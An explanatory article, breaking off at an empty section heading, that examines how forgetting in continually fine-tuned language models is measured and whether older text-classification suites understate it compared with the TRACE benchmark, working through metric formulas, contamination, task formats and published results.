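# Do conventional NLP benchmarks underestimate forgetting in language models? TRACE and other demanding tests of continual learning

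## What is forgetting in a language model, and how is it measured?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. What it can do depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Further training changes these weights again, which can make the model worse at something it could do before. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting if the loss is quick and severe. The field of continual learning aims to train one model on a sequence of tasks or data sets, usually without full access to the earlier data, while keeping the skills the model already has.

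For years, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) measured forgetting on sequences of older text-classification tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued in *TRACE* that these tasks no longer challenge large models, which may also have seen the data in earlier training. They built a benchmark of eight more varied tasks, also called TRACE. Whether such a benchmark reveals forgetting that the older ones miss depends partly on what researchers count as forgetting and how they measure it.

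### Why networks forget, and why developers keep training them

Experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 showed that simple neural networks drastically forget earlier material after even a little training on new data. Early researchers had expected forgetting to be mild. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986 that the many small weight changes made in learning a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. Networks forget because training moves the weights towards values that suit the current task, and without old examples in the mix, nothing stops them from leaving the values that suited the previous one. The same network can learn both tasks if their examples are interleaved, so the forgetting is not due to a lack of capacity.

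Retraining a large language model on everything usually costs too much. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, trains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good answers, so that it responds to a request instead of merely continuing it. Developers commonly add an alignment stage that uses human preferences to steer the answers. They may later want the model to know more about finance, write better Chinese or use a new tool. Wang and colleagues call retraining from scratch impractical in such cases, because it is expensive and high-quality data is hard to get. Developers therefore train the finished model further.

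Fine-tuning, the usual way to update a language model, means training it on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. Sequential fine-tuning trains the model on several tasks in turn with no protection against forgetting, and researchers use it as the baseline that protective methods have to beat. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, which needs far fewer computing resources. The sequential version is called SeqLoRA. Although the original weights stay fixed, the added matrices still change the model's answers, and in plain SeqLoRA each new task trains the same matrices as the last one.

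The simplest protection against forgetting is replay, which mixes some earlier data into the training on a new task. Developers of current models also use it. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes further training of Nemotron 3 Super, an open model with public post-training data. The developers mixed in some of that data, along with the original model's answers to chat and instruction prompts.

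### Two things a model can lose

Suppose a firm trains a chat model on medical questions and then on contract law. Afterwards the model may answer the medical questions less well than it did before the law training. It may also be worse at arithmetic, which was in neither data set. *Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls the first loss horizontal forgetting and the second vertical forgetting. Horizontal forgetting affects an earlier task in the training sequence, while vertical forgetting affects an ability the model had before the sequence began, and either can occur without the other.

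Much confusion in this field comes from treating the forgetting of earlier training tasks and the loss of a model's original abilities as the same thing. A method that protects the medical task may do nothing for arithmetic. Replay mainly protects the abilities that the replayed data exercises. Stored medical questions help with medicine, while general chat data of the Jupiter-N kind helps with the abilities the model had before this training. Wang and colleagues' replay condition uses both kinds of data, combining a tenth of the data from earlier tasks with examples from LIMA, a small general instruction set.

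The loss of general abilities is the form of forgetting that worries people who deploy models, and it still occurs. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) treats it as a common result of fine-tuning on narrow data, and proposes smaller weight updates on batches where the model's error is high, because those updates are the most likely to do damage. The loss is also hard to test for, because there is no clear limit to what counts as a general ability. According to *CapTrack* (2026), most earlier studies checked only a small fraction of the capabilities that matter in real use, and mainly stored knowledge. A study that finds no general loss may therefore have missed losses in abilities it did not test.

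### The score matrix

For earlier tasks the bookkeeping is tidier. It goes back to Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, who worked on image classifiers. After the model finishes each task, the experimenter tests it on the tasks and writes the scores in a new row of a table. The entry R(t,i) is the score on task i after the model has learned task t. Here is an invented case with three tasks:

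| Tested after learning | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 80 | – | – |
| Task 2 | 84 | 70 | – |
| Task 3 | 60 | 65 | 60 |

The diagonal (80, 70, 60) shows each task's score just after the model learned it, and the bottom row (60, 65, 60) shows the scores at the end. Each column tracks one task over time. Task 1's score rises a little before falling to 60.

Writing T for the number of tasks, average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row:

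Average accuracy = (R(T,1) + R(T,2) + … + R(T,T)) / T

In the example, the average is (60 + 65 + 60) / 3, or 61.7. Wang and colleagues call the same quantity "overall performance". It measures how well the final model performs across the sequence, but it cannot distinguish a model that learned a task and then forgot it from one that never learned it.

Backward transfer, or BWT, compares the bottom row with the diagonal. For each earlier task, take the final score minus the score at the moment of learning, then average:

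BWT = sum of (R(T,i) − R(i,i)) for i = 1 to T−1, divided by T−1

Task 1's score fell from 80 to 60 and Task 2's from 70 to 65, so the changes are −20 and −5, and BWT is their average, −12.5. The last task is excluded because no training followed it. A negative BWT means forgetting, while a positive one means that later training helped with earlier tasks, which does happen.

The forgetting rate starts from a different baseline. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, proposed measuring from the best score a task ever reached, not from its score when the model first learned it:

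Forgetting rate = sum of (highest earlier score on task i − R(T,i)) for i = 1 to T−1, divided by T−1

Task 1 peaked at 84, so its loss is now 24 points instead of 20. Task 2 still lost 5, so the forgetting rate is 14.5. The sign is also reversed from BWT, so a larger number is worse. Chaudhry and colleagues give the example of a task whose accuracy goes from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.6 and then 0.5. Forgetting is 0.3 by their measure, but the drop is only 0.2 by BWT, which doesn't count the temporary improvement. If no task improves after the model first learns it, the two measures differ only in sign.

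None of these formulas measures the loss of arithmetic ability in the firm's chat model. BWT starts from the diagonal, which records the model's score on each task just after training on it, and covers only tasks in the sequence. To detect a loss of general abilities, the experimenter must run separate tests before the sequence starts and again afterwards. Wang and colleagues added three measures for this kind of change.

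### One name, several numbers

BWT is usually calculated by dividing the total change in score on earlier tasks by the number of those tasks, T−1. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato do this, as does a recent survey, *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The formula printed in the TRACE paper divides by the total number of tasks, T, instead. On the invented scores, the total change of −25 gives a BWT of −12.5 with the usual formula and −8.3 with the TRACE formula, so the measured forgetting is a third smaller for the same model.

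Dividing by all tasks, rather than only the earlier ones, understates forgetting more when the sequence is short. If the true average loss is 10 points per earlier task, the printed formula gives 7.5 for a sequence of four tasks, 8.75 for eight and 9.3 for fifteen. Conventional suites often have only four or five tasks and TRACE has eight, so applying the formula to both would make forgetting look milder on the conventional suites even if the true average loss were the same.

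The TRACE results do not follow the formula printed in the paper, which can be checked against the full score matrices in its appendix. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model under full sequential fine-tuning, the changes on the seven earlier tasks add up to −0.578. Dividing by seven gives −0.083, the value in the table, whereas dividing by eight would give −0.072. The matrix for the same model with LoRA also fits division by seven. The published TRACE figures are therefore comparable with those of papers that use the usual convention, and the printed formula looks like a slip. Figures from later work that copied the formula into its own code may not be comparable.

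Other inconsistencies are harder to spot. Wang and colleagues report the loss just mentioned as −8.3% in their main table and as 8.3% in another, though a positive BWT elsewhere in the paper means improvement. Shi and colleagues describe BWT as the forgetting measure with its sign reversed, which makes it −14.5 on the invented scores, a third value under the same name.

Even when papers use the same formulas, their results can differ for other reasons, such as task order. Chen and colleagues ran SeqLoRA on T5-Large, an older and fairly small language model, with a conventional sequence of 15 text-classification tasks. Changing the task order lowered the forgetting rate from 44.9 to 19.8 and raised average accuracy from 34.5 to 55.8. The choice of divisor has a much smaller effect on long sequences, though it is easier to fix.

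### Why low forgetting can be bad news

A model that learns nothing can still have a BWT of zero, which indicates no forgetting. For example, it might score 20 on each task right after training on it and 20 again at the end. Chaudhry and colleagues call the failure to learn a new task intransigence, and they measure it as the gap between the model's score on that task and the score of a reference model trained on all the data together. A method that restricts changes to the weights too much will score well on forgetting and badly on intransigence.

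Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained classifiers on 20 tasks, each made of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle, with one pass through the data. When each task had its own small network, BWT was necessarily zero because no network saw a second task, and average accuracy was 0.56. Their own method, which stores some old examples and adjusts any update that would raise the error on them, reached an accuracy of 0.86 with a BWT of +0.05. An ordinary single network reached 0.53 with a BWT of −0.08, which fell to −0.40 when the network made five passes through each task instead of one.

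The amount of forgetting depends on the tasks, the model and how hard the experimenter trained it. BWT is therefore hard to interpret without average accuracy. Comparing two suites requires similar care, because if models barely improve on one suite's tasks, there may be little new skill for later training to destroy.

### Does the model know which task it faces?

Two experiments can use the same data in the same order and still differ greatly in difficulty. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) gives the example of a system that learns about cats and dogs first, and about cows and horses later. In task-incremental learning, the test always specifies which task each example belongs to, so the system only has to distinguish cats from dogs, or cows from horses. In class-incremental learning, the test doesn't specify the task, so the system also has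 to distinguish cats from cows, even though the two never appeared together in training.

The second problem is much harder. A class-incremental score can fall because the model confuses labels from different tasks, even if it can still distinguish labels within a task, such as cats and dogs. In the task-incremental case, a model can avoid forgetting entirely by keeping separate parameters for each task. For a language model, that could mean one set of LoRA matrices per task, provided something selects the right set.

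TRACE and similar suites are closer to task-incremental learning, because the task is clear from a prompt that asks for a summary or the next line of a program. Older work on text classification includes both task-incremental and class-incremental experiments. A forgetting figure from a class-incremental experiment is not directly comparable with one from TRACE, even if both use the same formula.

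### Two meanings of domain adaptation

Several TRACE tasks come from specialist domains. In one, the model classifies statements about monetary policy, and in another it summarises city council meetings. Training on these tasks is a form of domain adaptation. The term also covers what Shi and colleagues call domain-adaptive pretraining, in which developers continue pretraining a general model on a large body of unlabelled text from one field, such as medicine or law, before any fine-tuning on specific tasks.

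In a TRACE-style sequence, the model learns one task after another, each from a few thousand inputs paired with correct answers. In continued pretraining, it keeps predicting the next token, as before, but on different text. Continued pretraining also usually has only one stage. Of the 41 studies of domain-adaptive pretraining that Shi and colleagues collected, only one, on the programming model Code Llama, used two.

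BWT as defined above can't be computed after a single stage of training, because there is no earlier task in the sequence. Researchers can only compare the model's general abilities before and after, often with MMLU, a broad test of factual knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Of the 41 studies, 13 did not consider side effects at all. A claim that "domain adaptation causes little forgetting" could therefore rest on general tests after one round of training on medical text, or on BWT after eight different tasks, and little forgetting in one setting is weak evidence of little forgetting in the other.

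## Why might conventional task suites be too easy to show forgetting?

Much of the research on forgetting in language models uses two sequences of tasks, the standard suite and the long suite. Researchers assembled both from existing data sets made to test ordinary classifiers. The complaint that the suites are too easy is based first on their contents.

### The standard suite and the long suite

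The data sets in the standard suite come from *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015), which tested whether a neural network could classify text from its raw characters and did not study forgetting. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun found most public data sets too small for this, so they built eight large ones. Later researchers turned five of the eight into a continual-learning sequence. The model sorts news stories into 4 topics in AG News, Wikipedia articles into 14 categories in DBpedia, and questions into 10 categories in Yahoo Answers. In the Amazon and Yelp tasks, it predicts how many stars, from one to five, a reviewer gave. Experiments with the T5 model usually leave out Yelp, so the standard suite sometimes has four tasks and sometimes five.

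Razdaibiedina, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Progressive Prompts*, thought that three to five tasks made an unrealistically short sequence, and built the long suite of 15. They kept the five tasks above and added IMDB film reviews and nine tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests:

- MNLI, RTE and CB ask whether one sentence follows from another.
- SST-2, like IMDB, asks whether a film review is positive or negative.
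- QQP asks whether two questions mean the same thing, and WiC whether a word has the same sense in two sentences.
- BoolQ and MultiRC test reading comprehension, and COPA tests reasoning about causes.

Each task has at most 1,000 training examples per class. Chen and colleagues describe the long suite as widely adopted, and *JumpLoRA* (2026) still uses both suites to test a new method.

The items are short. The texts below are invented, but the questions follow the model instructions in *Resolving Conflicts in Lifelong Learning via Aligning Updates in Subspaces* (Zhou, Wu and Wei, 2025).

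| Kind of task | Text | Question | Options | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic (AG News) | The airline's shares fell 6% after it reported a loss. | What is the topic? | World, Sports, Business, Sci/Tech | Business |
| Sentiment (Yelp) | Cold soup, and an hour's wait for the bill. Never again. | What is the sentiment? | One to five stars | One star |
| Inference (MNLI) | 1: Maria sold her car in March. 2: Maria has never owned a car. | How are the sentences logically related? | Entailment, neutral, contradiction | Contradiction |

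### The tasks are simple for large models

In the TRACE paper, Wang and colleagues argue that most of these data sets test basic language understanding and do not challenge a large model. Some were already easy in 2015, when Zhang and colleagues found that a linear classifier that only counts words and short phrases misclassified 7.6% of AG News and 1.3% of DBpedia.

The same classifier got 45% of the Yelp ratings and 48% of the Amazon ratings wrong. The best network in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization* (2016) still got 32% and 36% wrong. Four-star and five-star reviews are hard to tell apart reliably, so accuracy on these tasks has a low ceiling even though they are simple. This helps explain why good results on the standard suite stop at around 80% accuracy. *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (2023) reports an average accuracy of 80.0%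 for T5-large trained on all the tasks at once, which avoids forgetting between them.

The claim that matters for forgetting is therefore that a large model starts close to the best score training could give it, whatever that score is. This is narrower than the claim that large models find the tasks easy. Zero-shot scores could show whether it holds for a particular model, but papers on continual learning often omit them. Papers have repeated the general complaint about easy benchmarks with little new evidence. For example, *CurLL* (Kalyan, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) says that existing benchmarks are often too simple or already part of instruction-tuning data, and cites TRACE for this.

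### Many of the tasks are in the Flan collection

The second form of the objection is that models may have already trained on the test material. In the Flan project, Google researchers rewrote existing NLP data sets as instructions with answers. For *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues wrote ten instruction templates for each of 62 data sets and tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on the mixture. Their evaluations include five tasks from the long suite (RTE, CB, BoolQ, MultiRC and COPA), and the mixture also had groups of sentiment and paraphrase tasks. *The Flan Collection* (2023) describes the larger 2022 version, which its developers released publicly.

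Wang and colleagues say in the TRACE paper that Flan includes the data sets of both suites, and that developers of leading models use Flan so widely that the suites have become less suitable for testing forgetting. A model that has practised a task during instruction tuning will have less to learn from it later. The model may also have practised the form of the question, because Wei and colleagues listed the possible answers in each classification prompt, much as continual-learning researchers now do.

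A data set's presence in a public collection does not prove that a given model trained on it, and for many models only the developer can check. *Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) similarly warns that when a model's training data is secret, researchers making benchmarks from instruction data have to choose data sets carefully to avoid this kind of contamination.

A task the model has already seen is still good for checking whether it has lost something it already had, even though it is a poor choice for watching the model learn something new and then lose it. It is therefore reasonable for Wang and colleagues to use BoolQ as one of TRACE's tests of general ability, although it is in the long suite and in Flan.

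### The answers are short labels of similar form

In all 15 tasks of the long suite, the model has to pick a label. *Data Efficient Adaptation in Large Language Models via Continuous Low-Rank Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes the data sets as classification tasks in one unified text format. Every prompt in the O-LoRA paper by Wang and colleagues consists of a task definition, the options, the text and the answer, in that order.

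The objection to this uniformity is less explicit in the literature than the previous two. *Scalable Language Model with Generalized Continual Learning* (2024) comes close to making it. The paper tests the older models BERT and T5 on the five classification sets. It tests LLaMA, a larger model, on three data sets from different fields, and stresses that the model must adapt to different output formats. TRACE was also designed for variety. Wang and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark as lacking diversity because it contains only English text-generation tasks, and the same criticism applies to a suite made only of classification.

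Uniform answer formats could reduce forgetting because every new task rehearses part of the old ones. A model that learns Yahoo Answers after AG News is still reading a paragraph and choosing a topic from a list. Learning to write Python or simplify German would not exercise that skill. However, a model that moves from labels to free text may start answering old questions in the wrong form. Its scores on a more varied suite will then drop sharply, even if it has lost no knowledge.

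### The scores cover only the trained tasks

Studies using conventional suites usually report average accuracy or backward transfer (BWT), which both measure performance only on the tasks in the sequence. In the TRACE paper, Wang and colleagues argue that these metrics leave out much of what matters for a modern chat model, namely how well it handles new tasks, follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Chen and colleagues likewise ask benchmark designers to use more diverse metrics and to consider how difficulty is spread across tasks.

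This objection concerns how researchers score the suites, and they can meet it without changing the tasks. The O-LoRA paper by Wang and colleagues, which shares its lead author and several others with TRACE, contains an example. The researchers first tuned LLaMA-7B on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, after which it scored 37.5 on the knowledge test MMLU. They then used ordinary LoRA to train it on the standard suite, which includes reviews and news topics. Its MMLU score fell to 23.3, about what guessing would give on four-option questions. MMLU was not in the training sequence, and adding this one test was enough to show the loss.

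O-LoRA, which steers each new task's weight changes away from the directions used by earlier tasks, kept the MMLU score at 33.6. The simple tasks were therefore enough to show the difference between a method that protects general abilities and one that does not.

### How an easy task can hide forgetting

Suppose a model scores 90 on a task before any training, rises to 95 after training on it, and falls back to 90 by the end of the sequence, a loss of 5 points. On a harder task, it starts at 20, rises to 60 and falls back to 20, a loss of 40 points. The second case looks eight times as bad when measured by BWT, but in both cases the model has lost everything it gained from training.

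One way to make the two comparable is to divide the loss by the gain:

Normalised loss = (peak score − final score) / (peak score − zero-shot score)

A value of 0 means that the model kept the whole gain, and 1 means that it lost the whole gain. This ratio is a piece of reasoning to make the problem visible, not a standard benchmark measure. Here it is on four invented tasks:

| Task | Zero-shot | Peak | Final | Points lost | Normalised loss |
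|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, gain lost | 90 | 95 | 90 | 5 | 1 |
| Hard, gain lost | 20 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 1 |
| Hard, half the gain kept | 20 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Easy, ends below its start | 90 | 95 | 70 | 25 | 5 |

The model that keeps half its gain on the hard task still loses four times as many points as the model that keeps none of its gain on the easy task. A researcher who compared only points lost would wrongly conclude that the second model retained more of its training.

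The last row shows the main limit of the argument. Later training can damage abilities that the model had from the beginning, so scores can fall below the zero-shot level. A model that starts at 90 on an easy task could still lose up to 90 points. An easy task hides forgetting only if later training removes the gains from training on that task but leaves the model's original ability intact.

The ratio also becomes unreliable when the gain is small. With 500 test questions, a score of 95 has a sampling error of about 1 point, which is a fifth of the gain on the easy task. If the gain is zero, the ratio is undefined.

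A low forgetting figure may also arise because the model already does well on the new tasks. Such a model makes few errors in training, so its weights change little and its earlier skills may suffer little damage. The figure would then be correct for that sequence of tasks, but a poor guide to how much the same model would forget when learning something difficult.

### An older and a newer model on the same suites

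If conventional suites have become too easy, then newer models should forget much less on them than older ones. Zhou and colleagues ran both kinds of model on both suites. They compared SeqLoRA, the unprotected baseline, with their own method, PS-LoRA, which penalises large changes to the weights, especially those that reverse earlier changes, and then merges the adapters. These are their average accuracies, each over three task orders:

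| Model and method | Standard suite (4 tasks) | Long suite (15 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| T5-large, SeqLoRA | 28.3 | 10.8 |
| T5-large, PS-LoRA | 79.6 | 75.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, SeqLoRA | 74.8 | 68.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, PS-LoRA | 80.8 | 76.3 |

The best method beats the unprotected baseline by 51 points on the standard suite and 65 on the long one with T5-large, but by only 6 and 7.5 points with LLaMA-2. The small gaps with LLaMA-2 strongly support the complaint that these suites are too easy, since they leave little room to rank methods.

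T5-large evidently learned the tasks well and then lost most of what it had learned. Zhou and colleagues report a BWT of −67.8 for SeqLoRA on the standard suite without saying which model they used, but only T5-large fits that figure. A loss of 67.8 points on three of the four tasks lowers the average by about 51. Adding that back to the final average gives T5-large an average of 79 just after learning each task, but would give LLaMA-2 an impossible 126.

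However, the two models differ in much more than their familiarity with the tasks. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat has 7 billion parameters, while T5-large has less than one billion. T5 has an encoder that reads the input and a separate decoder that writes the answer, while LLaMA-2 has only a decoder. LLaMA-2-Chat has also been through instruction tuning and alignment. Zhou and colleagues trained T5-large with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 8, and LLaMA-2 with a learning rate of 0.0003 and batches of 4. The higher learning rate alone could cause extra forgetting. The comparison therefore shows a large gap without identifying its cause, and experiments that control prior exposure can better test whether familiarity contributes to the gap.

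T5-large's scores on the long suite are also suspiciously low. Eight of the 15 tasks have only two possible answers, so random guessing among the options would average about 37 if every task counted equally. A model that scores 10.8 probably often gives answers that are not among the options, such as labels from a more recent task. Consistent with this, Razdaibiedina and colleagues found that after full fine-tuning on the long suite, T5-large averaged 7.4, but BERT-base, an older and smaller model, averaged 41.7. Their BERT experiments used a separate output layer for each task, which restricts the model to that task's labels. Some of T5's collapse may therefore be a problem with the form of its answers.

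The baseline also varies between papers. For SeqLoRA with T5-large, Wang and colleagues report 43.7 and 1.6 in the O-LoRA paper, while Zhou and colleagues report 28.3 and 10.8. The experiments are nominally the same, yet the first figures differ by about 15 points, more than many of the differences that researchers use these suites to measure.

The same O-LoRA paper also has a result that suggests the standard suite is not always too easy to show forgetting. The Alpaca-tuned LLaMA-7B averaged only 46.7 on the suite after sequential training with LoRA, compared with 76.8 with O-LoRA. It has about as many parameters as LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, so size alone cannot explain why LLaMA-2-7B-Chat held up so well. Forgetting can be even more severe on other conventional tests. In a class-incremental test of intent classification, where a model sorts requests by what the user wants, accuracy fell from 98%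 to 10%.

### GLUE tasks on more recent models

Haque (2025), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared 12 open models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Each model trained on four GLUE tasks in turn: SST-2, MNLI, MRPC (another paraphrase test) and CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. After each stage Haque tested the model on the tasks so far. "Forgetting" is the best accuracy on a task minus the final accuracy, and "learning" is the best accuracy minus the accuracy before any training. Dividing the first by the second gives the normalised loss described above. Six of the models show the range:

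| Model | Accuracy before training | Learning | Forgetting | Normalised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Orca-2-7B | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.185 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56 | 1.12 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 1.92 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.935 | 1.42 |

Accuracy cannot rise by 1.12, so the learning and forgetting figures appear to be sums over the four tasks. For most of the models, this reading roughly matches the change from the starting accuracy to the accuracy Haque reports after training. It does not fit Qwen2.5-14B, whose accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.80 even though the table shows more forgetting than learning, so that row may be unreliable.

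The arithmetic problem occurs with Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. By Haque's measure, Llama-2 forgot less than half as much as Qwen. But Llama-2 had learned very little. It lost nearly twice what it had gained and ended below its starting accuracy, while Qwen kept more than half of a much larger gain. Ranking the two models by forgetting alone would wrongly put Llama-2 first.

The results across the full set of models also fit the idea that a higher starting score reduces forgetting. Excluding Qwen2.5-14B, forgetting averaged 0.13 for the four models that started at 0.59 or above and 0.37 for the seven that started between 0.50 and 0.56. This is only suggestive, because the models are few and come from different families.

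But Haque's results contradict the assumption that recent models have already mastered such tasks. Guessing would score about 0.46 on these four tasks, and Llama-3.1-8B started at 0.56, not far above chance. It may have lacked the skill or had trouble producing the exact label Haque asked for. Either way, it had a lot of room to improve, and it later lost most of what it gained on tasks that the critics consider too easy.

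*ReCoLoRA* (Lu, 2026), a later study, found milder forgetting. Lu trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for 200 steps on each of six GLUE tasks, always in the order SST-2, MRPC, QNLI (which asks whether a sentence answers a question), RTE, QQP and MNLI. With plain LoRA and one run per model, average forgetting was 2.4 points for InternLM2.5-7B-Chat, 2.9 for Qwen3-8B, 5.5 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 10.5 for Mistral-7B. Lu averages over all six tasks. Averaging over only the first five, as in the usual forgetting rate, raises these figures to 2.9, 3.5, 6.6 and 12.6.

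Preventing forgetting can improve Qwen3-8B's score only slightly. Lu also trained a separate adapter for each task and always selected the right one at test time, which makes forgetting impossible. This averaged 89.6 over three runs, about 3 points higher than the 86.3 for plain LoRA in a matching set of runs.

The same model forgot little under plain LoRA, but the same six GLUE tasks were hard enough to show severe forgetting when its training schedule was bad. Lu's method first trains the part of the adapter aligned with the strongest directions in the original weights, and starts training the rest later. When Lu removed this delay and trained everything from the start, average forgetting rose from 2.4 to 23.3 points and varied greatly between runs.

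Both studies tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B, but their results were quite different. If Haque's figure of 0.59 is a sum, the model lost around 20 points on each of the three earlier tasks, compared with 6.6 in Lu's experiment. Lu used the instruction-tuned version and also scored the answers differently. Haque asked the model to return a label such as "not paraphrase". Lu compared the probabilities the model assigned to the permitted labels and took the highest, so the model could not lose points by answering in the wrong format.

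## What does TRACE contain, and what does it measure?

TRACE consists of eight data sets, on which a model trains one after another, and a group of tests of abilities the model had before that training. Wang and colleagues chose the data sets by three criteria that match the complaints about the conventional suites. The data had to be new enough that most language models had not trained on it, the tasks had to challenge large models, and the collection had to be varied.

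The paper has better evidence that the tasks are difficult than that they are new. Wang and colleagues gave five chat models, not yet trained on the tasks, six worked examples of each task in the prompt, and the models averaged between 39 and 47 out of 100. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model averaged 39 this way, compared with 56 when tested on each task just after training on it. Training therefore added about 17 points, and later training could erase at least that many. Wang and colleagues describe several of the data sets as new or the first of their kind, but they did not check whether any of the models had seen them. The code task uses Python programs from public GitHub repositories, a common source of pretraining data.

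### Eight tasks in four groups

The table lists the tasks in the order Wang and colleagues usually train on them. FOMC stands for the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Lengths are averages, measured in words for every task except the Chinese one.

| Task | Input | Expected output | Score | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-STANCE | A Chinese social media post and a target, such as a policy | A, B or C (for, against or neutral) | Accuracy | 127 characters |
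| FOMC | A sentence from Federal Reserve minutes, speeches or press conferences | A, B or C (dovish, hawkish or neutral) | Accuracy | 51 |
| MeetingBank | The transcript of a city council meeting | A summary | ROUGE-L | 2,853 |
| Py150 | The first part of a Python program | The next line | Edit similarity | 422 |
| ScienceQA | A school science question with options | The right option, with reasons | Accuracy | 210 |
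| NumGLUE-cm | An arithmetic problem that needs common sense | A number | Accuracy | 32 |
| NumGLUE-ds | Another type of arithmetic problem | A number | Accuracy | 21 |
| 20Minuten | A German-language news article | A shorter, simpler version in German | SARI | 382 |

Wang and colleagues class only three of TRACE's eight tasks as domain-specific: FOMC, MeetingBank and ScienceQA. C-STANCE and 20Minuten form the multilingual group, Py150 tests code completion, and the two NumGLUE tasks test mathematical reasoning. ScienceQA, though classed as domain-specific, covers only what schools teach. A fall in a model's average TRACE score is therefore weak evidence that it has lost specialist knowledge.

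FOMC is a typical short-label task. *Op-Fed* (2025) gives an example from the data, a sentence reporting that yields on long-term inflation-indexed US government bonds rose more sharply than yields on ordinary ones. The correct output is just the letter B, for hawkish, which means that the sentence points towards tighter monetary policy. A dovish sentence points towards easing, and a neutral one towards neither. The example does not mention policy, so the model has to learn how the annotators interpreted this kind of market news.

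MeetingBank requires a much longer output, and the scoring is less strict. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both the model's summary and the reference summary in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SAE-FD*, illustrate the task with the reference "The board approved the revised budget". Suppose a model writes "The board reviewed the budget" instead. The two share four words in order (the, board, the, budget), out of five in the model's version and six in the reference:

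ROUGE-L = 2 × 4 / (5 + 6) = 0.73

The score is high even though the summary misses the decision, which is the main thing a reader would want to know.

The other two generation tasks also give partial credit. Edit similarity for Py150 measures how closely the model's line of code matches the real one, character by character. SARI compares the model's simplified text with both the original article and a human simplification, and gives credit for keeping, deleting and adding the right words.

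### How varied are the answers?

Five of the eight tasks still have short answers. C-STANCE and FOMC are three-way classification tasks much like those in the conventional suites, although C-STANCE is in Chinese and its test targets did not appear in training. Zhang and colleagues, who followed the official scoring procedure, report that the output on these two tasks and on NumGLUE must match the reference exactly. On ScienceQA, only the first letter of the output counts, so the explanation the prompt asks for does not affect the score.

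The NumGLUE answers are numbers without any working. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, Sam has 9 dimes and gets 7 more from his father, and the target output is "16". A model that trains on thousands of such pairs practises answering maths problems without writing out the steps. ScienceQA answers, by contrast, include explanations. This difference matters when researchers test the model's reasoning after training.

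The average score on TRACE combines five accuracies with three measures of text similarity. A model that writes "hawkish" where the reference is "B" scores zero on that item, while a clumsy German summary still earns a good part of the available points. Papers also differ in the measures they use. Zhang and colleagues score 20Minuten with ROUGE-L instead of SARI, and their final LLaMA-2 model gets 22.5 on it, compared with 40.8 for the same base model in Wang and colleagues' main experiment. If the choice of measure explains this gap, it lowers Zhang and colleagues' average over all eight tasks by about 2 points.

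Zhang and colleagues also limit prompts to 512 tokens during testing, so the model sees less than a fifth of an average MeetingBank transcript. Wang and colleagues had chosen the task because it requires understanding the whole meeting.

### How much data does each task have?

Wang and colleagues say they randomly sampled 5,000 training items and 2,000 test items from each data set, for totals of 40,000 and 16,000. They also say they balanced the classes in classification tasks. Some later papers use smaller test sets. Zhang and colleagues, for example, report 500 test items per task.

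But some of the original data sets are too small for this. *LabelFusion-TS* (2026) reports 2,379 labelled sentences in the FOMC data. *NumGLUE* (2022), which introduced the arithmetic tasks, has only about 400 examples for the first of them, NumGLUE-cm. TRACE's versions of these tasks either contain many repeats or are smaller than its paper says.

The NumGLUE-cm test set appears to have 81 questions, judging by the published scores. Nearly all the accuracies for this task in the TRACE appendix are fractions of 81, rounded to three places. For example, 0.383 is 31/81, 0.247 is 20/81 and 0.272 is 22/81. The scores in Zhang and colleagues' paper fit the same pattern, including 38.3% (31/81) and 40.7% (33/81). Neither score would be possible with 500 questions, because every score would then be a multiple of 0.2%. A test set of 81 would also be about a fifth of the original 400 examples, a common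 proportion to hold back for testing.

NumGLUE-cm has only 81 questions, so each one is worth 1.2 points, and a score of around 40 has a sampling error of more than 5 points. A small rise or fall therefore means very little, yet the task counts for an eighth of the average score.

The amount of training would differ between tasks even if their datasets were the same size. In full fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues make one pass through the data for C-STANCE, FOMC and ScienceQA, and five for each of the other tasks. With LoRA, they make between three and seven passes, depending on the task.

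### Two task orders

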